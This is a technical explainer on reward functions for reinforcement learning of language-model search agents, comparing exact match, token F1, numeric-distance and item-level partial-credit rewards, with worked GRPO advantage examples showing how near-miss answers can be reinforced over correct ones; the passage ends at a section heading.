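# Rewarding near-miss answers: token F1, numeric distance and partial matches in reinforcement learning

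## Exact match, token F1 and numeric distance as training rewards

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. After training a model on large amounts of text, developers often improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. This method suits questions with known answers, such as trivia or mathematics problems, because a few lines of code can compare the model's answer with a reference answer stored in the dataset, without a person reading either.

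The training code needs a rule for scoring answers that are close to the reference answer. The strictest rule gives 1 for a match and 0 for everything else. More lenient rules give partial credit for an answer that shares words with the reference, a number near the right one, or a list with some of the right items. Developers can also ask a second language model, an LLM judge, whether the two answers mean the same thing. The rule matters because, in its plain form, this training gives the model no other information about which answers are right. If the rule rewards a wrong answer more than a right one, as the most widely used lenient rule sometimes does, training pushes the model toward the wrong answer.

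### One rollout, one number

Researchers call the model in training the policy, since it is in effect a rule for choosing the next output, and one complete attempt at a question a rollout. On a mathematics problem, a rollout is reasoning followed by an answer. The rollout is longer for a search agent, a language model that looks things up before it answers. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) describe the cycle in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*. The policy writes until it completes a search query. Generation then stops while a retriever fetches the best-matching passages and the program adds them to the text, and the policy continues from there. This repeats until the policy gives an answer or runs out of its budget of turns and tokens.

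The scorer grades only the final answer. In the setup of Jayadas and colleagues, each rollout gets a single score between 0 and 1, however many searches it includes, and intermediate steps get no reward. The training code also excludes the retrieved passages from the update, because the policy did not generate them. The model's only training signal for searching well is therefore the score of a final answer that may be three words long.

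### Exact match, cover exact match and token F1

*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample question from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles: who was the maternal grandfather of Princess Anna Elisabeth Louise of Brandenburg-Schwedt? The reference answer is "Frederick William I of Prussia". Suppose one rollout ends with "Frederick William I" and another with "Frederick William II of Prussia". The first answer is correct, and a human grader would accept it, but the second names the wrong king.

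Before comparing the two strings, the scorer normalises them by removing differences that don't matter. The usual method comes from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the reading benchmark of that name and ignored punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Wan and colleagues also convert everything to lower case. This leaves five words in the reference: frederick, william, i, of, prussia.

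Exact match (EM) gives 1 if the normalised answer equals the normalised reference, and 0 otherwise. An answer that names the right king but leaves off "of Prussia" gets 0, the same as an answer that names the wrong king.

Cover exact match gives 1 if the reference appears anywhere in the answer, so the answer can include extra words but can't omit any from the reference. A full sentence containing "Frederick William I of Prussia" scores 1. The two short answers still score 0 because neither contains the whole reference.

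Token F1 counts shared words. Let the answer have $a$ words and the reference $r$ words, and let them have $c$ words in common. Precision $P$ is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, recall $R$ is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$P=\frac{c}{a},\qquad R=\frac{c}{r},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2c}{a+r}$$

Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. A policy that answered with a whole encyclopedia article containing the answer would have a recall of 1 but a precision near 0, and would receive almost no reward.

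When the reference answer is "Frederick William I of Prussia", token F1 can score the wrong king higher than the right one. "Frederick William I" has three words, all of which are in the reference, so precision is 1, recall is 3/5 and F1 is 6/8, or 0.75. "Frederick William II of Prussia" has five words and shares four of them with the reference ("ii" and "i" are different tokens), so precision and recall are both 4/5 and F1 is 0.80.

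| Answer | Right? | EM | Cover exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frederick William I of Prussia | yes | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Frederick William II of Prussia | no | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Frederick William I | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Her maternal grandfather was Frederick William I of Prussia | yes | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| George II of Great Britain | no | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

Token F1 gives every word the same weight, so the numeral counts no more than "of", even though the numeral determines whether the answer to this question is correct. The George II answer scores 0.20 only because it shares the word "of" with the reference answer.

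A near miss is a wrong answer that scores above zero on a closeness measure, as both Frederick William II and George II do here. "Frederick William I" is a correct answer that the measure scores too low. Either kind of answer can score 0.75, so you can't tell from the score alone whether the answer is correct.

Many datasets reduce this problem by storing several reference answers per question, and the scorer keeps the best result across them. Adding "Frederick William I" as a second reference raises the short right answer to 1 on every measure, while the wrong king stays at 0.80 on token F1. But cover exact match now gives the wrong king full marks, because Jayadas and colleagues define it as a substring test and "frederick william i" occurs inside "frederick william ii of prussia". Matching whole words would prevent that.

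Published definitions of token F1 differ slightly in how they treat repeated words. Rajpurkar and colleagues compare bags of tokens, which count every repetition, while Wan and colleagues compare sets, which count each word once. The answer "Prussia, Prussia, Prussia" scores 0.25 under the first definition and 0.33 under the second, but the two nearly always agree on ordinary short answers. When the reference is a list, a scorer can also use answer-level F1, which applies the same formula to whole answers instead of words and counts each answer as a hit or a miss.

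### Numeric distance

Word overlap works badly on numbers. Wan and colleagues give another sample question, from the assistant benchmark GAIA, about how many at bats a certain New York Yankee had in the 1977 season. The reference answer is 519. Answers of 520 and 12 both get an F1 of 0 because neither shares a token with it.

A numeric proximity reward uses the size of the gap. Write $y$ for the reference number and $\hat y$ for the model's. The reward is some function of $|\hat y-y|$ that equals 1 when the gap is zero and falls as the gap grows. One simple version takes the error relative to the reference:

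$$r=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{|\hat y-y|}{|y|}\right)$$

With 519 as the reference, 520 earns 0.998, 500 earns 0.963 and 12 earns 0.02. The designer has to choose how fast the reward falls, and it is easy to choose badly. Here the exact figure earns only 0.002 more than a figure that is one off, which gives the model little reason to look the number up properly. A steeper function, or a bonus for the exact value, would widen the gap. Whatever the slope, 500 earns the same reward whether the model misread a table or guessed a plausible total for a regular player.

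### From scores to updates

A reward does nothing until an algorithm turns it into a change in the model. Many search agents use GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The algorithm samples a group of $G$ rollouts for one question, scores each, and gives rollout $i$ the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the rollout's reward, $\mu$ is the group's average reward, which serves as the baseline, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When one score covers the whole rollout, every token the policy wrote in it receives the same advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. A clipping rule limits how much the objective can improve by moving token probabilities away from those that produced the sample. In *DeepSeekMath* the rewards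 came from a second, trained model, but the formula applies equally to EM or token F1.

Suppose four rollouts on the Prussian question end in four different answers.

| Answer | Reward (EM) | Advantage (EM) | Reward (F1) | Advantage (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frederick William I of Prussia | 1 | +1.73 | 1.00 | +1.05 |
| Frederick William I | 0 | −0.58 | 0.75 | +0.21 |
| Frederick William II of Prussia | 0 | −0.58 | 0.80 | +0.38 |
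| George II of Great Britain | 0 | −0.58 | 0.20 | −1.64 |

A human marker would disagree with both columns. With EM, the algorithm discourages the short correct answer as strongly as the wrong answer, George II, while with token F1 it encourages both, but the wrong one more.

If the first rollout is removed, no remaining answer matches the reference word for word. All three EM rewards are then 0, so none differs from the mean and the group contributes nothing to learning. Token F1 still separates the three answers, with advantages of +0.61 for the right king, +0.80 for the wrong one and −1.41 for George II. This provides a learning signal, but it reinforces the wrong king more than the right one.

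The rewards produce no update whenever they are all equal within a group, whatever their level. This happens with four perfect answers, and also with four answers that name the same wrong king and score 0.80 each, so token F1 makes such groups rarer but does not eliminate them. As written, the formula divides zero by zero in these cases, which is why later versions in Wan and colleagues and in *MGE-PO* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator. The version in *DeepSeekMath* also penalizes the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself. That penalty still applies when the rewards are equal, but it contains no information about the answers.

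How often a group contains no exact match depends on its size and on how hard the question is. If each rollout has a 5% chance of an exact match, a group of $G$ rollouts has none with probability $0.95^G$, or 77% for the five rollouts per question that Jayadas and colleagues sample, 66% for the eight that Wan and colleagues sample, and 4% for the 64 in *DeepSeekMath*. Rollouts with live web searches are slow and cost money, so groups tend to be small on the tasks where exact matches are rare.

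One remedy is to change the training questions rather than the reward. Wan and colleagues had the model attempt each question in their training pool 256 times, with an LLM judge's verdicts as the reward, and kept only questions of medium difficulty. From a harder dataset they kept questions the model got right between 2.5% and 10% of the time, and from easier datasets those it got right between 2.5% and 50% of the time. This left 5,512 questions.

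Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, which matters for partial credit. Suppose half the rollouts in a group answer "Frederick William I" and half answer "Frederick William II of Prussia". The rewards are 0.75 and 0.80, the standard deviation is 0.025, and the advantages are −1 and +1. A group split evenly between rewards of 0 and 1 gets the same advantages. The 0.05 difference here comes only from the words "of Prussia", but it pushes the model toward the wrong king, Frederick William II, as strongly as a difference of 1 would.

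Wan and colleagues, crediting earlier work, describe the general form of this bias, in which questions with a narrow spread of rewards get extra weight. They saw no clear gain when they trained with a variant of GRPO that drops both the division and a correction for rollout length. But that run used a judge's right-or-wrong rewards, which cannot produce a group split between 0.75 and 0.80, so it doesn't show how much the division hurts under token F1.

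### How a grading measure became a reward

Token F1 began as a way to grade reading comprehension tests. SQuAD has 107,785 questions on Wikipedia passages, and each answer is a stretch of the passage that a crowdworker highlighted. Two people often highlight slightly different stretches. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answers against other people's, humans reached 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on token F1. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match gives that pair 0, while token F1 more fairly gives it 0.67.

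The reading models of the time learned to predict where the reference answer started and ended in the passage, and did not train on EM or F1 directly. The survey *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) explains that these scores are not differentiable. They do not change smoothly when the model's parameters change slightly, so ordinary gradient training cannot use them. Reinforcement learning can, because it only needs a score for each sampled answer.

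To argue for switching, *DCN+* (Xiong, Zhong and Socher, 2017) used a question about which team people consider one of the greatest in basketball history. The reference answer was "the Golden State Warriors team of 2017". Training on positions penalises "Warriors" as heavily as "history", since neither has the right start and end, whereas token F1 gives them 0.29 and 0. *DCN+* therefore added a reinforcement term whose reward was the F1 of a sampled answer minus the F1 of the model's current top-ranked answer. This difference is an advantage in the same sense as GRPO's, with a different baseline. It has the same weakness on the Prussian question, where sampling the right answer, "Frederick William I", would receive a reward of −0.05 if the model ranked "Frederick William II of Prussia" first.

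The mixed training objective brought a small gain. The full system scored 74.5% EM and 83.1% F1 on SQuAD's development set, and removing the objective lowered those scores by 0.7 and 1.0 points. A change to the network's architecture contributed more. Xiong and colleagues found the policy extremely difficult to learn from the F1 reward without the older position-based training, because the space of possible answers was too large to explore by sampling. *Reinforced Mnemonic Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2017) adopted the F1 reward and combined it with position-based training in the same way.

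Two other systems from 2017 are closer to today's search agents. *R³* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) used the reward to train a ranker, which picks the retrieved passage for the reader model to use. The reward was 2 for an exact match, the token F1 for a partial overlap and −1 for no overlap. The full reference scores 2 and the wrong king still scores 0.80. Any near miss scores less than half as much as an exact match. The short right answer stays at 0.75, below the wrong king, because the bonus for exact matches doesn't apply to right answers that are worded differently.

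In *Ask the Right Questions*, Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to reword *Jeopardy!* clues before passing them to a fixed question-answering system, with the token F1 of the returned answer as the reward. The full system, which also learned to choose among the answers to 20 rewordings, beat the question-answering system alone by 11.4 points of F1. Even with this graded reward, all the rewordings of a question often earned the same score. Buck and colleagues discarded such questions when training the component that chose among answers, which removed about half of the data.

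Token F1 returned as a reward in 2025, when researchers began training large language models to search. These models write their answers freely, whereas the question-answering models of 2017 could only copy a span from a passage, so they can phrase a correct answer in many more ways that fail an exact match. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, first rewarded their model for issuing searches in the correct format. In a second stage, the reward was the token F1 of the final answer, minus 2 if the format was wrong. Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearcher*, used GRPO to train an agent on the live web, with a reward of token F1 for a well-formed rollout and −1 for a malformed one. They chose F1 because their datasets have short reference answers, and they expected that longer answers might need a more sophisticated reward.

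Training rewards have always varied between agents. Search-R1, another agent from early 2025, rewards exact match alone, but Wan and colleagues cite seven research agents that trained on token F1. Newer systems still use it. In *PiCA* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a separate model scores each search step for progress toward the answer, and the reward at the end of the rollout is still a format check plus token F1.

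## The case for partial credit

The main argument for partial credit is about questions that the policy almost always gets wrong, since a group whose rollouts all score 0 teaches it nothing. If each rollout has a probability $p$ of an exact match, independently of the others, a group of $G$ rollouts contains no exact match with probability

$$(1-p)^G$$

If each rollout has probability $p=0.02$ of being correct, all five rollouts for a question fail with probability $0.98^5$, or about 90%. The model would therefore learn nothing from about nine questions in ten.

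| Chance of an exact match per rollout | No match in 5 rollouts | No match in 16 | No match in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| 2% | 90% | 72% | 27% |
| 10% | 59% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 33% | 3% | under 0.1% |

Zheng and colleagues trained DeepResearcher on 256 questions per step, with 16 rollouts per question and up to ten tool calls per rollout on the live web. If 2% of rollouts matched exactly, about 185 of those questions would have no matching rollout and so produce no update under an exact-match reward, wasting nearly 3,000 of the step's 4,096 rollouts. Reducing the chance that a question has no exact match to below 10% would take 114 rollouts per question.

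Success rates of a few percent are realistic at the start of training. In *ReSearch*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained search agents on MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions each need two to four linked facts. An untrained model with 7 billion parameters matched the reference answer on 3.8% of questions from memory, and on 6.2% when given the results of one search. The much smaller model that Jayadas and colleagues trained on the same dataset began at 4.5% to 4.8%.

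These averages understate the problem, because some questions are much harder than others. If every question had a 4.5% success rate, 79% of five-rollout groups would be empty. If 9% of questions had a 50% success rate and the rest had a 0% rate, the average would still be 4.5%, but 91% of groups would be empty.

Token F1 can still rank the rollouts in an empty group. Suppose the question is when the discoverer of comet 35P/Herschel–Rigollet was born. The discoverer was Caroline Herschel, and the reference answer is "16 March 1750".

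| Final answer | Exact match | Token F1 | Advantage (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1750 | 0 | 0.80 | +1.21 |
| 6 March 1750 | 0 | 0.67 | +0.82 |
| 1750 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.32 |
| 15 November 1738 | 0 | 0 | −1.17 |
| (ran out of searches) | 0 | 0 | −1.17 |

With token F1, the update favours the three attempts that found the right astronomer over the one that looked up her brother William and the one that never answered. The argument depends on word overlap tracking progress, which it sometimes doesn't, as the example of the wrong Prussian king shows.

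Jayadas and colleagues suggest that exact match did worst of the three rewards they compared because of empty groups, in which all the rewards are equal. Their exact-match runs had the smallest gradients, meaning the weakest push on the model's parameters, for all three random seeds. But they did not record how often groups were empty, so this remains a hypothesis. They also point out that using groups larger than their five might fix the problem without partial credit.

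### Right answers in other words

Exact match creates more empty groups by scoring some right answers 0 because of their wording. Chen and colleagues considered it too strict even for grading their finished agents, so they added an LLM judge. On HotpotQA, another dataset of multi-step questions, their best 7-billion-parameter agent scored 43.5% on exact match and 63.6% with the judge. If the judge accepted every exact match, nearly a third of the answers it accepted would have earned nothing from an exact-match reward.

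The gap is proportionally larger before training. The untrained model that matched 3.8% of MuSiQue references from memory got 10.4% right according to the judge. With five rollouts per question, and assuming all questions are equally hard, 83% of groups would have no rewarded rollout at a 3.8% success rate, compared with 58% at 10.4%. On these numbers, wording alone would leave a quarter of the groups without any reward, though some of the gap may come from a lenient judge.

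Token F1 gives a reworded answer some credit as long as it shares a word with the reference. Wan and colleagues say this rewards answers that are substantially correct but not identical to the reference, and *R-Search* (2025) uses F1 to train another search agent because it is "moderately strict". But two wordings of the same answer may share no words, so the need to credit reworded answers supports using an LLM judge at least as strongly as it supports token F1.

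### Format penalties and floors

A search agent's reward must also handle rollouts that the program can't read. The scorer finds the final answer by its tags, and the search tool needs a well-formed request. Two designs from early 2025 show the main options.

In DeepResearcher, the program checks the format first. If a tag is missing or the structure is broken, the rollout gets the −1 penalty regardless of its answer. Only well-formed rollouts receive their token F1.

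ReSearch instead scores the answer before considering the format. The program computes the token F1 of the final answer and uses any score above 0 as the reward. If F1 is 0, the reward is 0.1 for a well-formed rollout and 0 for a malformed one.

$$r_{\text{DeepResearcher}}=\begin{cases}F_1 & \text{format valid}\\ -1 & \text{format invalid}\end{cases}\qquad r_{\text{ReSearch}}=\begin{cases}F_1 & F_1>0\\ 0.1 & F_1=0,\ \text{format valid}\\ 0 & F_1=0,\ \text{format invalid}\end{cases}$$

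To answer one of Chen and colleagues' training questions, the agent must identify a country as Mexico and then name the winner of its 2018 presidential election. The reference answer is "Andrés Manuel López Obrador".

| Final answer | Rest of the rollout | DeepResearcher reward | ReSearch reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrés Manuel López Obrador | valid | 1 | 1 |
| López Obrador | valid | 0.67 | 0.67 |
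| Enrique Peña Nieto | valid | 0 | 0.1 |
| López Obrador | broken search tag | −1 | 0.67 |
| Enrique Peña Nieto | broken search tag | −1 | 0 |

With the −1 penalty, even a perfect answer cannot make up for a malformed rollout. The 0.1 floor lets the policy receive some reward before it gets any answers right. Jayadas and colleagues tested a version of the floor on their small model. Early in training, the average reward was 0.113 with the floor and 0.072 with plain F1. The two policies produced exact matches about equally often, and the extra reward came from formatting.

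The floor replaces the F1 score instead of being added to it, so an answer with an F1 of 0.5 earns 0.5. As a result, a rambling correct answer can earn less than a short wrong one, which gets the floor. This happens when the reference is one word and the answer contains it among 20 or more words, because F1 then falls below 0.1.

In a group where no answer overlaps with the reference, the two designs have identical effects. Suppose 15 rollouts are well-formed but wrong and one is malformed. The rewards are fifteen 0s and a −1 in the first design, and fifteen 0.1s and a 0 in the second. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale, so in both cases the wrong answers get an advantage of +0.26 and the malformed rollout gets −3.87. The update carries information only about formatting, and that disappears once every rollout is well-formed.

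The designs differ when one of the answers scores above 0. For example, a group of four rollouts might contain one with an F1 of 0.8, two well-formed wrong answers and one malformed rollout. With the −1 penalty, the malformed rollout brings the group's average reward below 0, so the well-formed wrong answers get a small advantage of +0.08. With the floor, they get −0.47.

Other systems have adjusted these rules. *MemSearcher* (2025) keeps the 0.1 floor but gives 0 to any malformed rollout. *StepSearch* (2025) also gives malformed rollouts 0 but has no floor. *SIGHT* (2026) adds 0.1 for using the search tool only if the answer's F1 is above 0, so a policy can't get the bonus by searching and then answering at random. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) rewards token F1 only when it is at least 0.3. That threshold would remove the 0.20 given to the George II answer for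 matching the word "of", but the answer naming the wrong Prussian king would still receive 0.80.

### Long lists and tables

The case for partial credit is strongest when the answer is a list or a table. *WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example question that asks for every national park in New Zealand at the end of 2017, with each park's year of establishment, area, island and regional councils. The answer has 13 rows and five columns, or 65 cells. If an agent got each cell right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete the table perfectly in 3.6% of attempts. At 90% per cell, that falls to 0.1%. Real mistakes cluster, which changes these figures, but perfect tables are rare in measured results too.

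*WideSearch* (2025) is a benchmark of 200 such tasks. It counts a task as a success only if the whole table is right. Its creators consider that measure too coarse for detailed analysis, so they also report row F1, which counts whole rows, and item F1, which counts cells. On this benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter system that Xu and colleagues trained reached an item F1 of 40.0% and a row F1 of 15.3%, but got only 0.4% of tables perfectly right. With four attempts per task, it produced at least one perfect table on 1.0% of tasks, so under an all-or-nothing reward, 99% of those groups of four attempts would have earned no reward.

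Stronger agents can find nearly everything on a list and still miss many of the details. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) tested twenty web agents on Korean tables and reports a case where F1 was 92.8 for identifying rows but 53.7 for getting whole rows right.

Xu and colleagues used item F1 as the main part of their training reward, with small bonuses for producing a valid table and using the browsing tool, and a penalty for excessive length. Compared with the untrained model in the same multi-agent setup, item F1 rose from 31.2% to 40.0% and row F1 from 8.4% to 15.3%. Perfect tables rose only from 0.0% to 0.4%, so nearly all of the improvement was in partly correct tables, which would get no credit under an all-or-nothing reward. Their ablations varied the agents and the training data but not the reward, so they don't show how well an all-or-nothing reward would have done.

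### WebLeaper's item-level reward

*WebLeaper* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for item-level credit. The team, at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, wanted agents that gather many facts in few steps, so they built training tasks with dozens of target entities (people, dates, countries and so on). The simplest tasks come from a single Wikipedia table. Harder ones combine tables, for instance to find authors who have won both the Nobel Prize in Literature and the Booker Prize. The hardest don't name the starting point, so the agent must, for example, work out from clues that a certain prizewinner is William Golding and then find other British authors who won both prizes.

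The targets include intermediate entities as well as final answers, and the score counts every target the agent finds at any step. A rollout can therefore earn credit for assembling the two lists of prizewinners even if it combines them wrongly.

Tao and colleagues reject each of the standard rewards for these tasks. An all-or-nothing reward is almost always 0 when a task has dozens of targets. Exact match and token F1 both give 0 to "USA" when the reference is "United States", and such mismatches add up over a long list. If one in 20 correct entities were worded differently from its reference, every entity in a correct list of 40 would match only 13% of the time. An LLM judge could handle different wordings, but Tao and colleagues argue that it becomes inconsistent when it checks a long list at once, and that a separate call for every entity costs too much during training.

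One solution starts with a similarity score $s(h,g)$ between 0 and 1 for a retrieved entity $h$ and a reference entity $g$. The scoring method depends on the type of entity. Names can use near-exact matching, for example, while more abstract items may need a judge. A judge takes more resources, so this approach uses one only when needed.

Let the agent retrieve $m$ entities $h_1,\dots,h_m$, and let there be $n$ reference entities $g_1,\dots,g_n$. Soft recall takes the best match for each reference entity and averages the results. Soft precision does the same for each retrieved entity:

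$$R_{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,s(h_j,g_i),\qquad P_{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{i}\,s(h_j,g_i)$$

The reward is a weighted F-score:

$$r=\frac{(1+\omega^2)\,P_{\text{soft}}\,R_{\text{soft}}}{\omega^2 P_{\text{soft}}+R_{\text{soft}}}$$

With $\omega=1$, this is ordinary F1. A larger $\omega$ gives more weight to recall and a smaller one to precision. The weight is adjustable because the automatically built reference sets may contain a few entities too many or too few.

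Suppose there are ten reference entities and the agent retrieves eight entities. Six match perfectly, one has a similarity of 0.8 and one matches nothing. Soft recall is 6.8/10, or 0.68, and soft precision is 6.8/8, or 0.85. The reward is 0.76 with $\omega=1$, 0.71 with $\omega=2$ and 0.81 with $\omega=0.5$, whereas an all-or-nothing reward would be 0.

As in token F1, precision keeps the agent from scoring well by collecting everything it sees. An agent that retrieved 100 entities, including all ten targets, would have perfect recall but would receive a reward of only 0.18 with $\omega=1$. With $\omega=2$ it would receive 0.36, so favouring recall raises the reward for padding. The formula also scores each retrieved entity separately, so listing one correct entity under several names raises precision unless the program merges duplicates.

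Before reinforcement learning, Tao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on example rollouts, which they also selected using partial credit. They kept rollouts that had found more than 30% of the targets and averaged more than one target per ten steps. They then ran GRPO on a mixture of about 500 of the new tasks and existing question-answering data, which kept its original, often all-or-nothing rewards. Training stopped after 135 steps, when the team ran out of resources for web access.

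| Benchmark and measure | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, accuracy | 37.8 | 38.8 |
| GAIA, accuracy | 69.9 | 73.2 |
| xbench-DeepSearch, accuracy | 69.0 | 72.0 |
| WideSearch, perfect tables | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| WideSearch, row F1 | 23.0 | 31.0 |
| WideSearch, item F1 | 45.4 | 48.5 |

The largest gain was in complete rows, and the number of perfect tables rose by the equivalent of five of the benchmark's 200 tasks. Scores also rose on the first three benchmarks, which ask for a single answer, so learning to collect many entities did not make the model worse at those. The team did not train a version with an all-or-nothing reward on the same tasks, so the results show that reinforcement learning with this mixture helped, but not how much of the gain came from partial credit.

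### F1 rewards in 2025 and 2026

Token F1 was one of the two standard answer rewards for search agents in 2025. Besides DeepResearcher, ReSearch and R1-Searcher, it appeared that year in *StepSearch*, *ZeroSearch*, *R-Search* and *MemSearcher*. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025) list representative rewards in a table in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, and only Search-R1's exact match and ReSearch's F1 simply compare the answer with the reference. They also note that rewards based only on the final outcome are often too sparse for long searches, which is a reason to score the intermediate steps as well.

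F1 remains common in 2026, often as one part of a larger reward. *SAAS* (2026) uses it as a "smoother accuracy signal" than right-or-wrong scoring, and penalizes unnecessary searches only when F1 is 1. *AutoSearch* (2026) has the agent give a provisional answer after each search, and rewards the search by how much that answer's F1 exceeds the previous best. If successive answers score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the second search gets no reward and the third gets 0.3. In *Agents-K1* (2026), where the task is to extract entities and relations from text, answer-level F1 contributes up to 0.7 of the reward and formatting contributes the other 0.3.

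*SEEDS* (October 2026) still scores the final answer by exact match, but adds a separate bonus for opening useful documents. On HotpotQA, a document counts as useful if the dataset's annotators marked it as supporting the answer, even if the answer appears elsewhere. Rollouts that all end in wrong answers can therefore earn different rewards, even though near misses get no credit.

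## The case for exact match

A search agent can learn from exact match alone. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained language models to search Wikipedia, using questions from HotpotQA and from Natural Questions, a set of mostly simpler factual questions. The reward was

$$r=\mathrm{EM}(\text{answer},\ \text{reference})$$

with nothing added for formatting, for searching or for getting close. Jin and colleagues left out a format reward because their models already kept to the required structure. They avoided a trained reward model because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the form of the reward, and because such a model adds cost and complexity. These are reasons for using a simple rule, and they would support token F1 about as well.

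The best 7-billion-parameter model trained with search and an exact-match reward averaged 43.1% exact match over seven datasets. An untrained model given retrieved passages averaged 30.4%, and a model trained by reinforcement learning without search averaged 27.6%. The policy also learned to search more often during training. In one example, a trained model checked its answer even though no part of the reward was for checking. When asked where the singer behind the perfume "Curious" was born, it looked up the perfume, then Britney Spears's birthplace, and then ran a third search to check that the answer was McComb, Mississippi.

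The training questions were fairly easy, though. When given passages, the untrained model already matched about 30% of the reference answers in HotpotQA and 35% of those in Natural Questions. At a 30% success rate, only 17% of five-rollout groups would contain no exact match. Most of the runs also used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older algorithm in which a second network, the critic, predicts the reward and supplies the baseline. If the critic predicts 0.3 and the rollout scores 0, the advantage is negative even when every other attempt at the question fails too. Search-R1 therefore shows that exact match can be enough, but it doesn't show this for questions the policy almost never gets right.

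### How GRPO inflates a near miss

The main technical argument against partial credit concerns the groups it is meant to help. Suppose five rollouts try the Prussian question from earlier. Four share no word with the reference, and the fifth answers "George II of Great Britain", which earns 0.20 for the word "of". This group can be compared with one in which the fifth rollout is exactly right.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of the fifth rollout |
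|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.0 |

The update reinforces a chance overlap exactly as strongly as a correct answer. The size of the reward makes no difference, because a lone positive reward $r$ in a group of $G$ always gets the advantage

$$A=\frac{r-r/G}{r\sqrt{G-1}/G}=\sqrt{G-1}$$

An overlap worth 0.01 would also get about 2.0.

Exact match limits this amplification because its rewards are only 0 or 1. With eight rollouts, the standard deviation of a group containing both is between 0.33 and 0.50. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use this bound to explain why they kept 0/1 rewards for a model that recommends films and books. The alternative was to reward a title by the share of Reddit users who had suggested it. A title suggested by one user in 40 could then get the same advantage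 as a title suggested by all 40. One run with this reward diverged, but another, with controls on output length, did about as well as the 0/1 version. They therefore describe the amplification as a worst case.

Two other papers connect the problem to noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates, and this bound grows as the spread of rewards for a question shrinks. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division improved results when a trained model supplied dense, noisy rewards, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and accurate.

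The obvious reply is to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) only subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group, so the fifth rollout gets an advantage of 0.2 for the chance overlap and 1.0 for the correct answer. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO without the division, subtracts the average of the whole group and gives 0.16 and 0.80. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that these two baselines are equivalent up to a constant factor, here 1.25, which a change in learning rate absorbs. With either method, the correct answer gets five times the advantage of the chance overlap.

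This reply addresses the equal-advantage calculation, but near misses can still dominate if they are common enough. Suppose 2% of rollouts match exactly, groups have five rollouts, and every group without an exact match contains one near miss worth 0.2. About 90% of groups then reinforce a lone near miss, and 9% reinforce a lone correct answer. With the division, near misses get about ten times as much total push as correct answers. Without it, they still get about twice as much. This does more damage when the near misses share a habit, such as giving vague answers, because those pushes add up, whereas pushes toward unrelated wrong answers may largely cancel.

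### The answer each reward favours

Exact match also gives an uncertain policy a clear target. Let $q(y)$ be the probability, given what the rollout has found, that the reference answer is $y$. The expected scores for answering $a$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{EM}]=q(a),\qquad \mathbb{E}[F_1]=\sum_y q(y)\,F_1(a,y)$$

The first is highest when $a$ is the most probable reference, but the second can be highest for an answer that has no chance of being the reference.

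Suppose an agent is asked for Caroline Herschel's date of birth, 16 March 1750. It is sure of the month and year but gives the 16th a probability of only 30%, with the rest spread over other days in March. Under exact match, the full date has an expected score of 0.30 and "March 1750" scores 0. Under token F1, the expected scores are 0.77 and 0.80, so the agent scores higher on average by leaving out the day.

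Token F1 also weakens the incentive to find the day. If another search raised the probability of the 16th to 60%, the best expected score would rise by 0.30 under exact match but by only 0.07 under token F1.

This advantage has a limit, because exact match favours the most probable string rather than the most probable meaning. Suppose the reference is "Frederick William II of Prussia" with probability 40%, and "Frederick William I" or "Frederick William I of Prussia" with probability 30% each. Frederick William I is the likelier king, at 60%, but exact match favours answering "Frederick William II of Prussia" because the 60% is split between two strings. Token F1 favours the likelier king, with an expected score of 0.85 for "Frederick William I of Prussia" and 0.79 for "Frederick William II of Prussia".

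### Making exact matches less rare

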